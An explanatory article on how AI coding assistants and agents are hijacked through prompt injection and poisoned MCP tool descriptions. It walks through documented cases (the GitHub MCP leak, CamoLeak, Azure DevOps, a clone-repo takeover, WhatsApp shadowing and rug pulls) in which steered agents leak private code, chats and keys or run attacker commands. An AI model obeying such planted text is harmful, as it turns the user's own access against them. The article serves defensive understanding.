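# Prompt injection and poisoned metadata: how AI assistants are led to misuse the access they are given

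## How an assistant gets its access and why text can steer it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. Someone with no authority over the software writes text that the model receives with its other input and follows as an instruction. When language models only answered questions, the usual result was a misleading or embarrassing reply. The attack became more dangerous when developers connected models to tools for opening files, running programs, querying databases and sending messages. An assistant, or agent, is a language model run in a loop with such tools so that it can read, decide and act for a person or an organisation. Programmers use assistants to write and repair code, and companies use them to sort email, update records and do other routine work. The injected text can be in almost anything an assistant reads, including a bug report, a web page, a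 configuration file or a tool's metadata, which is the name and description the model uses to work out what the tool is for.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a login fault that a customer has reported. The model only produces text, so it cannot open the report or the code itself. An ordinary program around the model does that. Anthropic, which makes the coding assistant Claude Code, calls this program the harness. The harness accesses files, runs commands, checks permissions, and calls the model again after each step.

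Michael Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. The loop begins with a prompt, the full text that the model receives. The prompt opens with a system message whose content OpenAI controls, the definitions of the available tools, and a set of instructions specific to the model. Codex then adds a note on which folders the assistant may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions it has collected from the user's files, and the current working directory. The programmer's request comes last.

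The model receives all this as tokens, integers that stand for fragments of text, and generates more tokens. These form either a reply to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. If the model requests a tool call, Codex executes it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model. The customer's report enters the prompt this way, followed by the source files and the test results. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user, and a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

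Each call runs with inherited access, meaning the files, credentials and permissions that an assistant can use because its user, builder or host system holds them. A coding assistant started from a programmer's terminal can usually read what the programmer can read and use the keys stored on that machine, unless someone has restricted it. Codex restricts its command tool with a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a program can reach. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only that tool, so tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

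Most of those outside tools arrive through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which assistants discover and call tools built by others. MCP's *Architecture* (2026) defines the host as the application the user runs, such as Claude Code. A server is a program that offers tools, either on the same machine or over the internet. The host creates one client for each server to handle the messages between them. The client fetches the server's tool list, and the host places the tools' names and descriptions in the model's prompt. When the model requests a tool call, the client passes it to the server and brings back the result. Servers do not see the whole conversation. The host combines the material from all of them and is responsible for the user's consent. MCP's page on tools recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but it requires no particular interface for this.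 Adoption has been fast, and in July 2026 MCP's maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of their main development kits.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) recalls that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. SQL injection works on websites that paste a visitor's input into a database command. A visitor who types a piece of database code into the name field can change the command to read or erase records. Both attacks are possible because trusted and untrusted text are mixed, and the shared name can lead readers to expect that the same fix will work for both.

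Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which they send the command with blanks in it and supply the visitor's values separately. The database treats whatever arrives in a blank as a value, so no input can become part of the command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that language models offer nothing equivalent. The programmer's request and the customer's bug report reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model processes all of it in the same way to predict the next token. David C therefore thinks developers will probably never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

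Codex attaches a role to every message to indicate how much weight the content should have, with system messages at the top and the user's messages lower down. Developers train models to respect such labels and to treat the output of tools as information only. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how far this training reaches by examining models' internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from that activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. They then took user messages from 200 real conversations and relabelled them as tool output. In all four models tested, the classifier still identified the text as the user's, with an average probability of 76 to 88%. It should have identified the text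 as tool output if the labels determined how the models represented it.

Ye and colleagues also linked this confusion to behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, they kept the hostile command fixed and varied the text around it. The success rate rose from 2% for the commands that the classifier rated least like a user's message to 70% for those it rated most like one. The models they examined internally had at most 120 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the largest systems. But the finding explains why a correct label can still be ineffective. The model uses both the label and the wording to infer who is speaking, and the attacker controls the wording.

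*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that map instructions and data into the same vector space without enforcing a separation between them. The proof does not rule out prevention in a different architecture. It also gives no estimate of how often attacks succeed, and that rate can be very low. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, which Willison discussed in his posts tagged "lethal-trifecta", none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three models running in Claude Code. That result covers only the attacks tested, however, whereas a parameterised query gives a guarantee against all inputs.

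Even perfectly separating instructions from data would not prevent every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can corrupt the arguments of a tool call even when the model follows no outside instruction. For example, if a bug report names an attacker's software package as the one to install, an assistant can install it while treating the report purely as information.

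### Direct and indirect injection

Early discussion of prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing, trying to get a chatbot to break its rules or reveal its hidden instructions. This is direct prompt injection, though Willison calls much of it jailbreaking and regards it as a separate problem. It is of little use to an outsider if the assistant works only for its user, because the person typing already has the access that the assistant has.

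In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for instructions planted in material that a system is likely to retrieve while it works for an innocent user. They demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing chat, code-completion engines, and test applications they built on GPT-4. In some of the routes they listed, which are passive, the attacker puts text on a public web page or in a code repository and waits for a system to fetch it. Email is an active route, because the attacker can send the text straight to an assistant that processes the inbox. Users can also introduce the text themselves by copying a passage from a hostile site.

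Greshake and colleagues foresaw a wide range of harm, including data theft, intrusion into connected systems, fraud, falsified summaries and denial of service. Much of this was still a forecast in early 2023, because few products could act on what they read. Products have since gained tools that let them act, and *LLM agents security duality* (2026) notes that this access allows a manipulated prompt to cause incorrect actions rather than just incorrect text.

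### The confused deputy

Computer security called this kind of failure the confused deputy problem long before language models existed. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

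Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. It was stored in a system directory and kept a file of usage statistics there, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open that file because the compiler had permission to write to it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

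Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the staff who installed it, and had no way to express which one it meant to use for a given file. The parts of the story correspond closely to those of a steered assistant:

| At Tymshare | With a steered assistant |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The model together with its harness |
| Permission to write in the system directory | Inherited access |
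| The customer who named the billing file | The author of the injected text |
| The file name, supplied as ordinary input | The injected text, supplied as a bug report, email or web page |
| The operating system, which checked the compiler's permission | The file system or online service, which checks the assistant's credentials |
| The billing records | Whatever the attacker wants to read, change or delete |

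Hardy also observed that the code for writing debugging output was correct when it was first written and became wrong later, when someone granted the compiler the extra permission. Assistants become vulnerable in the same way. One that only summarises public bug reports can do limited damage, but it becomes dangerous when its owner connects it to the company's private code, even if the model and the reports stay the same.

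The comparison with Hardy's confused deputy is inexact, because the Tymshare customer ran the compiler himself, whereas the author of an indirect injection never uses the assistant. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves the term for cases closer to Hardy's, such as when an employee who isn't allowed to see the salary database asks an agent that has access to it. The broader use is now common, and *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes it this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

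Hardy's remedy applies less well to assistants. He proposed capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which he did not have. This works because the compiler's code fixes in advance which capability serves which purpose. An assistant makes that choice each time, based on text that an attacker may have helped to write. David C therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and concludes that designers should limit what the deputy can do, which is the approach behind the permission-based remedies.

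### What an attack needs

Willison lists three conditions for data theft. The assistant must have access to private data, take in content that an attacker can influence, and have some way to send information out. When all three hold, injected text can direct the assistant to fetch the data and send it out. His example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone may file, access private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that made the private material visible. He is wary of MCP because it encourages people to combine tools from different makers, and tools that are harmless separately can meet all three conditions when combined.

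Removing any one condition prevents the theft, and the outbound channel is usually the easiest to give up. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, limits outgoing network requests. According to its help page, which Willison quotes, injected text can still affect the behaviour or accuracy of a response.

Many harms need fewer than the three conditions. Deleting a database takes only untrusted content and a tool with permission to delete, and the attacker doesn't need to learn or receive anything. The same is true of altering source code or shutting down a service. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) lists running arbitrary commands, modifying files and sending unauthorised emails alongside data theft, and notes that such effects can outlast the session. An assistant can also delete the wrong files by mistake, without an attacker,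 which Willison treats as a separate problem.

Some attacks benefit from a user's private data without sending it to the attacker. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack in which a seller adds instructions to a product's description, which a personal assistant then reads while choosing among three options for its user. The assistant drew on the user's stored preferences to argue for the seller's product. The share of cases in which the user approved that product rose by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in the three test environments. Language models played the users, so the size of the effect on people is unknown.

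### Where the attacker stands

In all these cases, the attacker starts with only the ability to write text that the assistant will read. The attacker has no account on the victim's system, no stolen password and no program running there. Filing an issue on a public project, sending an email, editing a web page or publishing a tool is enough. These acts are ordinary and permitted, but as Wang and colleagues point out, permission to publish something does not include authority to direct someone else's agent.

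An outside attacker may not know when an assistant will read the text, which tools it has or where the valuable files are. Greshake and colleagues noted early on that the model can make up for much of this ignorance, since an attacker may be able to state a goal and leave the steps to the model. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the seller knew nothing about any user and wrote one set of generic directions, and the assistant filled in each user's personal details.

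David C advises designers to assume, as the worst case, that an attacker whose injection works has direct access to every tool the assistant can call. A login check doesn't stop this attacker, because the request comes from the real assistant with a valid credential. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to a division of roles that was rare in older software: one party asks for the task, the model chooses the action, the harness holds the credentials, and a separate service carries out the request. The service can confirm which agent is calling, but it can't tell from the credential whether the user's request or a stranger's bug report prompted the call.

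## Instructions hidden in issues, code and web pages

Indirect prompt injection often happens when a developer asks an assistant to read something an outsider wrote. The developer may want a summary of new bug reports, an opinion on a proposed change, or help installing an unfamiliar project. The request is harmless, but to carry it out the assistant has to read the outsider's text, including any instructions planted there. Unlike in an unattended build job, someone is present who could notice the attack and stop it, but the developer often sees very little of what the assistant reads and does.

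### A public issue that led to private repositories

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, keeps projects in public or private repositories. Anyone can file an issue (a bug report or suggestion) on a typical public repository. Many developers keep public and private repositories under one account, and the credential that lets an assistant read the public issues may also give it access to the private code.

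Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), which the security company published on 26 May, demonstrated the theft described in Willison's GitHub example. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner set up an account with a public repository for a simple Pacman game and several private repositories containing personal information. They connected the account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, through GitHub's official MCP server. The attack then ran as follows:

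1. An outsider files an issue on the Pacman repository. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, quotes the text, which praises the project, complains that its author is not widely recognised, and proposes a remedy that begins with reading the author's other repositories.
2. The owner asks the assistant to look at the open issues in the public repository.
3. The assistant calls the tool that fetches issues, and the harness adds the outsider's text to the prompt.
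4. The model follows the planted request and calls the tools that read the private repositories. GitHub permits this because the credential belongs to the owner.
5. The model writes what it has found into a pull request on the Pacman repository, where anyone can read it.

The pull request disclosed the owner's salary, their plan to move to South America and details of the private repositories. The model was Claude 4 Opus, which was very recent at the time. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner describe the injected text as relatively simple.

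All the tools in this attack were genuine, and GitHub's server worked as intended. Invariant Labs calls this pattern a toxic agent flow, meaning a harmful sequence of tool calls that indirect prompt injection sets off without compromising any tool. The danger is hard to see in any single step, because a developer might well want an assistant to read a private repository or, on another occasion, to open a public pull request.

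Approval prompts are less useful than they appear. Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Milanta and Beurer-Kellner note that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop monitoring individual actions. Even a user who read every prompt would have had to connect a request to open a private file with an issue the assistant had read several steps earlier. The final call was the easiest to judge, since it contained the private text and a public destination.

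Invariant Labs argues that GitHub cannot solve the problem by patching the server, because the flaw lies in how the agent combines material from different places. It recommends giving the assistant access only to the repositories it needs, and offers a rule that restricts each session to one repository. That rule would have blocked the attack at the fourth step, but it would also block legitimate work across several repositories, such as updating a library and the program that depends on it. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, so it has an interest in the recommendation. However, a developer can get part of this protection by issuing the assistant a credential that covers only one repository.

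In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its hosted MCP server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. The company said the scanning, which is free for all users, would help protect against prompt injection. Scanning works on credentials because they tend to have recognisable formats. It would probably have missed the personal information in the Invariant Labs demonstration, such as a salary and a plan to move abroad, which has no such format.

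### What the person sees and what the model reads

The text of the Pacman issue was visible to people, and the attack relied on the owner having the assistant read it rather than reading it themselves. Other attacks hide the text from people.

A browser turns a web page's source text into the page on the screen. The source can include headers, descriptive data and comments that the browser does not display. People use these comments to leave notes for themselves or other editors, and hidden comments are a documented feature of GitHub issues and pull requests. An assistant that receives the source instead of the displayed page also reads the comments, so it can read text in a pull request that a developer viewing the same page does not see.

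Attackers and pranksters regularly hide instructions in parts of a web page that human visitors never see. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses in which about 70% of the injections were hidden this way.

Developers of assistants could remove undisplayed text before the model reads it. The model would then receive roughly the same text that the person sees, though some legitimate notes would be lost. This would not have helped with the Pacman issue, and it is little use for source code, where programmers want the assistant to read the comments. In 2026 the AI Now Institute demonstrated an attack that spreads instructions through a library's source code and targets assistants checking the library for security problems.

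### CamoLeak and the way out through images

GitHub Copilot Chat is an assistant built into GitHub's website that answers questions about code, including pull requests. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes a flaw that the company's researcher Omer Mayraz found in Copilot Chat in June 2025. Mayraz put instructions in a hidden comment in a pull request's description. The repository's owner received the usual notification, which did not show the comment. When another user opened the pull request and asked Copilot to explain it, Copilot followed the hidden instructions.

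Copilot worked with the permissions of whoever was asking, so a comment written by someone with no access to a company's private code could direct Copilot to that code when an employee asked about the pull request. Mayraz first got the data out by having Copilot produce a link with private text encoded in its address, but the user had to click it. An image needs no click because the browser requests it automatically, and that request can carry information to the server that holds the image.

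Security researchers already knew about leaks through images. In *GitHub Copilot Chat*, Willison described a 2024 leak in the version of Copilot Chat that runs inside the code editor VS Code, and listed earlier cases in products including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Amazon Q. GitHub fixed the 2024 leak by blocking images from untrusted domains. GitHub's website had a similar restriction, a content security policy, which limits where the browser may load a page's material from.

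The restriction had an exception for Camo, a GitHub proxy that fetches outside images and serves them from GitHub's own domain so that project pages can include pictures stored elsewhere. Camo accepts only addresses that GitHub has signed in advance, which should prevent an attacker from creating a new address that contains stolen text. Mayraz showed that signed addresses could still carry information, because the injected instructions could influence which of them the chat displayed. He used this to extract the description of an undisclosed vulnerability from a private project, and to make Copilot search a private codebase for cloud access keys and send out the result.

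Legit Security rated the flaw's severity 9.6 out of 10 on a common scale for software vulnerabilities. GitHub reported that it had fixed the flaw by 14 August, by turning off images in Copilot Chat entirely. The public learned of the flaw on 8 October, according to the OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025).

Turning off images closed the automatic channel, but Mayraz had also shown harms that don't depend on images. His hidden comment made Copilot recommend a malicious software package to the user, who would have had good reason to think the advice was Copilot's own. If the user installed the package, the attacker could run code on the user's machine.

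### The Azure DevOps finding

A similar flaw appeared the following year in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing code and managing software projects. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reports the July finding from the company Manifold Security. An attacker puts instructions in an invisible comment in a pull request. When a developer reviewing the change has an assistant read it, the instructions steer the assistant into fetching data with the reviewer's permissions and posting it to the pull request. The attacker can read the data there and needs no server to receive it. The attack is most valuable where reviewers can see more than contributors can, for instance when a company takes code from outside contractors.

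Microsoft had already deployed a relevant defence called spotlighting, which marks text from outside sources so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. Microsoft had applied it unevenly, leaving gaps that an attacker could use. Consistent marking would close those gaps, but it would probably have the same weakness that Ye and colleagues found in role labels.

| | GitHub MCP, May 2025 | CamoLeak, October 2025 | Azure DevOps, July 2026 |
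|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text | A readable issue on a public repository | A hidden comment in a pull request | A hidden comment in a pull request |
| Access used | The account owner's credential, which covered private repositories | The permissions of the user who asked Copilot | The permissions of the reviewer |
| Way out | A new pull request that anyone could read | Images loaded through GitHub's own proxy | A post on the attacker's pull request |
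| Vendor's measures | Scanning of tool calls for credentials, added later | All images turned off in the chat | Spotlighting, unevenly applied |

In all three cases, the data left through a service the developer was already using. Blocking assistants from contacting unfamiliar websites would have stopped none of these attacks, and a company could hardly block GitHub or Azure DevOps, which its developers need for their work. Besides filtering network traffic, companies have to control what the assistant may write, and where, on the sites it can reach.

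### A repository with no malicious file

The planted text in these cases contained requests the user had not made. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, published on 25 June, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) built an attack that needs no such request. They work at 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding and reporting vulnerabilities in AI systems.

A developer gives Claude Code a link to a public repository and asks it to get the project running. Claude Code reads the setup notes, installs the listed packages and tries to start the program. The program stops with an error message containing an instruction to initialise it first and the command for doing so. Claude Code runs that command as a routine fix. The command starts a script that retrieves a configuration value from an internet record the attacker controls and executes that value as a command. This opens a connection that lets the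 attacker operate the developer's machine with the developer's permissions. The terminal shows two unremarkable lines about setting up the platform.

The attacker can then read any keys and passwords available to the developer's programs and install a way to return later. The attacker already has a live connection, so they need no other way to send the data out. The harmful command is not in the repository, so a scan of the files cannot find it. The attacker can also replace the command at any time without changing the project, so a clean result one day does not show what the script will run the next.

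Hall and Engelbrecht write that every file in the repository would pass review. That is probably too strong, since a careful reviewer could object to a script that executes whatever it has just downloaded, although some legitimate installers do the same. A developer who followed the setup notes by hand would also have fallen for the attack, and malicious projects relied on developers doing so before coding assistants existed. The difference is that an assistant goes straight from the error to the repair, where a person might have paused and opened the script. The demonstration shows that the attack can work on Claude Code, but it does not give a success rate.

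This case is difficult for defences that teach a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. The developer asked the assistant to set up the project, and an assistant can't install a project without following its author's instructions. Acting on the ordinary documentation and error message was part of the task, so neither needed the special status of a rules file, which a coding assistant loads as standing instructions.

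Hall and Engelbrecht therefore want assistants to show what a setup command will run, including the contents of any script it starts and anything the script downloads. The developer would still have to read and understand this information. They also advise treating setup instructions from unfamiliar repositories as untrusted code, which in practice means running them in a sandbox that holds no valuable credentials. Blocking the network as well would have prevented the script from retrieving its command, but installing a project usually requires some network access.

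NVIDIA researchers had presented a similar result, reached by a different method, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. They placed untrusted text where developers' assistants would read it, and showed that this could let an attacker run code on the developers' machines. They attributed the result to two properties that make assistants useful: models are built to be helpful, and developers increasingly let them act on their own.

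### Attempts outside the laboratory

Researchers carried out all of these attacks as demonstrations. Measuring what real attackers do is harder, because an injection on a web page shows only that somebody attempted an attack, and a detector's alarm may be false.

In April 2026 Google published a study that searched the public web for prompt injections. It used Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots each contain two to three billion pages. The researchers first looked for familiar phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Most matches were harmless, because research papers and security blogs quote the same phrases to explain the attack. The researchers then used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each passage was out of place on its page, and people checked the results.

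Much of what remained was not criminal. Some site owners planted pranks, such as an order to change the assistant's tone. Others wanted AI summaries to include certain context, or assistants to recommend their business over competitors. Some tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finished loading. Google found a small number of injections aimed at stealing data, and several that would have deleted the files on a user's machine if an assistant had obeyed them. Google thought the deletion attempt it examined was unlikely to succeed, and it saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

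The malicious category grew by 32% between scans in November 2025 and February 2026. Google took this as a sign of growing interest and expected attacks to become more numerous and sophisticated. A search for familiar phrases can miss unusual wording, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media and everything behind a login. The scans therefore cannot cover email or private repositories, where an attacker targeting a particular victim might prefer to plant text.

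The scan of 1.2 billion addresses found roughly 15,300 injections, or about 13 per million. Check Point Research lists sabotage and product promotion among the motives, and notes that marketers and publishers, as well as hackers, plant such text. It also cites ten verified cases on live sites that aimed at fraud, data destruction or theft of access keys. The security company Forcepoint published these cases in the same week that Google published its findings, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

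Check Point's security products inspect the prompts that customers' AI systems receive. According to Check Point Research, these products' detections of long malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, approaching 1% of observed prompts in May, while detections of short payloads stayed roughly level. The company infers that indirect injection is increasing, because long payloads are more typical of attacks carried in documents, web pages and tool output.

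The inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Check Point also reports that prompts have grown longer as agents take in more outside material, which gives a detector more text to flag, rightly or wrongly. Google's experience with security blogs shows how easily harmless text can resemble an attack. Even a correct detection does not mean that an assistant followed the instruction. The figure of nearly 1% is also not comparable with 13 per million, because it covers prompts sent to the AI systems of a security company's customers rather than pages on the open web, most of which no assistant may ever read.

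Criminals have begun to trade in the technique. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, found people on closed forums developing, refining and advertising tools for indirect prompt injection. The tools embed instructions in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations, and cost $150 a month, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In the coming months, Proofpoint expects to see injections in calendar invitations and in attacks that spread through online advertising.

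Advertisements for injection tools show that sellers expect customers, but they are poor evidence that the tools work. Check Point Research describes how criminals bought purpose-built AI models such as WormGPT, then largely lost interest because the services were technically weak. Injection tools could also prove weak and lose buyers, or they could improve quickly, since their makers can draw on the detailed demonstrations that security companies publish.

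There are far fewer confirmed cases of harm than attempts. Google's and Check Point's figures count planted text and alarms, not assistants that obeyed or people who lost data. Invariant Labs stole from an account it had set up for the purpose, and the Hall and Engelbrecht attack was also a demonstration. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents classifies CamoLeak as an incident rather than a hazard, but its stated reason is a "security breach risk and potential harm to users". Anyone who counts incidents from such a database would count this flaw as a harm that occurred.

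The shortage of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that thefts are rare. A successful attack leaves few suspicious traces, because every action the service records was permitted, and the instruction that caused those actions may be in a comment that isn't visible on the page.

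## How poisoned tool descriptions work

The planted text in the previous attacks did nothing until someone gave the assistant a reason to read it, such as a request to look at open issues. A tool's metadata reaches the model without such a request, because the model has to know in advance which tools it can use. Tool poisoning exploits this by putting instructions for the model into the metadata. Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer introduced the term in Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025), eight weeks before the company's GitHub demonstration.

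### From the server to the model

After a user adds an MCP server, the client requests a list of its tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the current specification, illustrates the reply with a weather tool. The server returns the tool's name, a display title, a one-sentence description and a schema listing the parameters it accepts. The only parameter here is the location, with a note that it should be a city name or zip code. The host puts this definition in the prompt along with those from every other connected server. If the user later asks whether to take an umbrella in New York, the model picks the tool by its description and uses the note to fill in the location.

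The model is the main reader of a tool's description, even though the specification calls the description "human-readable", and honest developers write with the model in mind. For a tool that creates shopping baskets, the same page advises developers to state in the description how long a basket lasts, so that the model can take this into account. If a client removed all such guidance, legitimate tools would work less well. The format also has no way to mark where information about the tool ends and an instruction about something else begins.

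The user usually sees much less of a tool's definition than the model does. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer found that many clients showed people a simplified version, or none of it. A user might approve a tool that appeared to add two numbers while the model read several more paragraphs. Clients differ, and some may have changed since April 2025. The current specification recommends that applications make clear which tools they expose to the model, but a client could arguably do that by listing only their names.

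### Four ways to poison a definition

The simplest method is to put the instructions in the tool's main description. Invariant Labs built a tool for adding two numbers that also accepted a third, free-text parameter. Its description contained instructions to read two files first and pass their contents in that parameter. One was the file where the code editor Cursor stores its MCP settings, which often include credentials for other servers. The other was a private SSH key, which programmers use to log in to other machines. Cursor's assistant read both files and sent their contents to the server with the numbers.

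This attack works only if the user has installed the server and asks for a sum, and the assistant can read the files. Calling the attacker's tool sends its arguments to the attacker, so the attack needs no separate channel for sending out the data. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog didn't show the stolen key, even when expanded.

An attacker can also use the notes on individual parameters. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) includes parameter specifications in the metadata that an attacker can poison. The attacker might write that a field must contain the contents of some private file, and the model would then collect the file to fill in the field. The client has to pass these notes to the model for the tool to work properly, so the attacker only needs a user or reviewer to read the main description and skip the schema. This variant best suits a tool that the model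 actually calls, since the notes describe the call's arguments.

In the third variant, which Beurer-Kellner and Fischer call shadowing, the description of one tool changes how the assistant uses another. They connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and to a malicious server that offered only the adding tool. According to the adding tool's description, all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. The assistant then sent every message to that address, even when the user had named a different recipient.

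Shadowing works only if the host loads both servers' definitions into the same prompt and the attacker correctly guesses which trusted tools the user has. Guessing is easy for popular servers, because anyone can inspect their tool lists. MCP recommends that clients distinguish tools with the same name, for example by adding a prefix that identifies the server. This prevents accidental mix-ups, but a description on one server can still refer to a tool on another.

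In the fourth variant, the rug pull, the server offers a harmless definition, waits for the user to approve it, and later substitutes a poisoned one, which can use any of the other three methods. This works only if the client accepts the new definition without asking the user again. Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that the operator of a remote server can make the change at any time without the victim doing anything. A server that runs on the user's machine changes only when the user installs an update, which gives people a chance to inspect it, though Schneider thinks few do. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer compare the rug pull to an older problem with software packages, whose owners can add harmful code in a later release. Plugins whose code changes after installation pose the same risk.

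### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (Beurer-Kellner and Fischer, 7 April 2025) demonstrates an attack that combines shadowing with a rug pull. The user has connected an assistant to a legitimate WhatsApp server, which lets the assistant read and send messages, and to a second server that the attacker controls.

The attacker's server offered one tool, which returned a random fact of the day. At installation, the tool's description was a single harmless sentence. The second time the server started, it supplied a different description under the same tool name, and the client did not alert the user. The new description instructed the model to send outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and to include the user's recent chats, on the pretext that a relay service required them.

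When the user next asked Cursor's assistant to send a message, it called the genuine WhatsApp tool with the altered recipient and text, sending the private chats from the user's own account. The attack could steal only chat history that the assistant had already fetched into its prompt, but an assistant that handles a user's messages will often have fetched some.

The attacker's tool never ran. The model only had to read its description, so a log of the assistant's tool calls would have listed only trusted tools. Refusing every call to the fact-of-the-day tool would not have protected the user. A sandbox around the attacker's server would not have helped either, because the only harmful thing the server did was return text. WhatsApp's encryption protects messages in transit between phones, but the assistant read them after they were decrypted. Two days later, Willison described rug pulls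 and shadowing as cases of the confused deputy problem.

The user still had to confirm the WhatsApp call, but the dialog named a trusted tool that they had just asked the assistant to use. It showed the recipient as a phone number without a name, which someone who relies on a contact list might not recognise, and it displayed only the beginning of the message. A dialog with the contact's name and the full text would have given the user a reasonable chance of noticing the attack. MCP now recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before calling it, to prevent this kind of data theft.

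### Influence before any approval

The security company Trail of Bits calls this weakness line jumping because the attacker's text reaches the model before the check that should stop it. MCP's main protection against a harmful tool is that the host asks the user for approval before calling it. By then, the tool's description is already in the prompt and may have influenced everything the model has done.

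Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* demonstrates the problem using a tool description that falsely claims every command on the user's operating system needs a certain prefix. The prefix opens the files in the user's home directory to everyone on the machine. The clients and models that the company tested, including Claude Desktop, added the prefix to commands they ran through other tools.

The attack also defeats the separation between servers, which is meant to limit the damage one bad server can do. The model reads the tool definitions from every server and can call tools on any of them, so it can carry out one server's instructions with another server's tools.

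Some of the harms Trail of Bits describes involve no tool call. A poisoned description could lead the model to suggest insecure code, or to leave serious warnings out of a summary of security alerts. The user would have no call to approve, and the result would look like ordinary advice from the assistant. Trail of Bits presents these as possibilities and does not report testing them.

A poisoned description can also include an instruction that takes effect only after a trigger. In Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), the description directs the model to forward the whole conversation when the user types a chosen phrase, such as "thank you". The tool definition doesn't have to change, so a client that checks only for changes would not catch the attack. Someone who read the full description before approving the server could still find the instruction.

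Some approvals still help against line jumping. The user has to add the malicious server, and stealing files or messages still takes a tool call that a client can show to the user. But this call often goes to a trusted tool for an apparently good reason. Trail of Bits adds that people tend to consult assistants about things at the edge of their own knowledge, where they would struggle to spot a harmful addition to a command. Many coding assistants also let users turn off approval for commands.

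The July 2026 version of MCP removed the opening handshake between client and server, so poisoned text no longer arrives at a fixed moment of connection. The client still has to fetch tool definitions before the model can use them. According to Model Context Protocol, clients can now also cache tool lists, so a definition may come from a stored copy instead of a fresh request.

### Poisoned descriptions and poisoned results

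A tool's output can also contain malicious text, as it did when GitHub's server returned the text of the Pacman issue. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer tested this in an experiment they added to their WhatsApp post on 9 April. They removed the malicious server and sent the victim a WhatsApp message instead. When the assistant listed the victim's chats, the message entered the prompt as part of the tool's output, and the assistant leaked the victim's contacts.

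An attacker who uses a tool's results needs only a way to get text into them, in this case the victim's phone number, but the text has no effect unless the assistant retrieves it. A poisoned description is harder to place, because the user has to install the attacker's server. Once the user does, the description is in the prompt for every task in which that server is available, whatever the task.

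The instructions from the first WhatsApp experiment didn't work when Beurer-Kellner and Fischer moved them into a message, so they had to adapt the wording. They suggest that developers may have trained models to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, and that results may be less prominent in the prompt.

### How often models comply

All these demonstrations used a few products and hand-picked examples. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of tool poisoning, covering 45 working MCP servers with 353 genuine tools. In each case, the researchers added a poisoned tool to a server's real tool list, gave the model a harmless request and recorded the tool call it produced. For example, the user might ask for a new file, while the poisoned description claimed that the assistant had to read a private key before any file operation. A language model drafted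 the cases, and people checked that the server's genuine tools could carry out the harmful action. The abstract reports 1,348 cases, but the breakdown by attack type adds up to 1,497.

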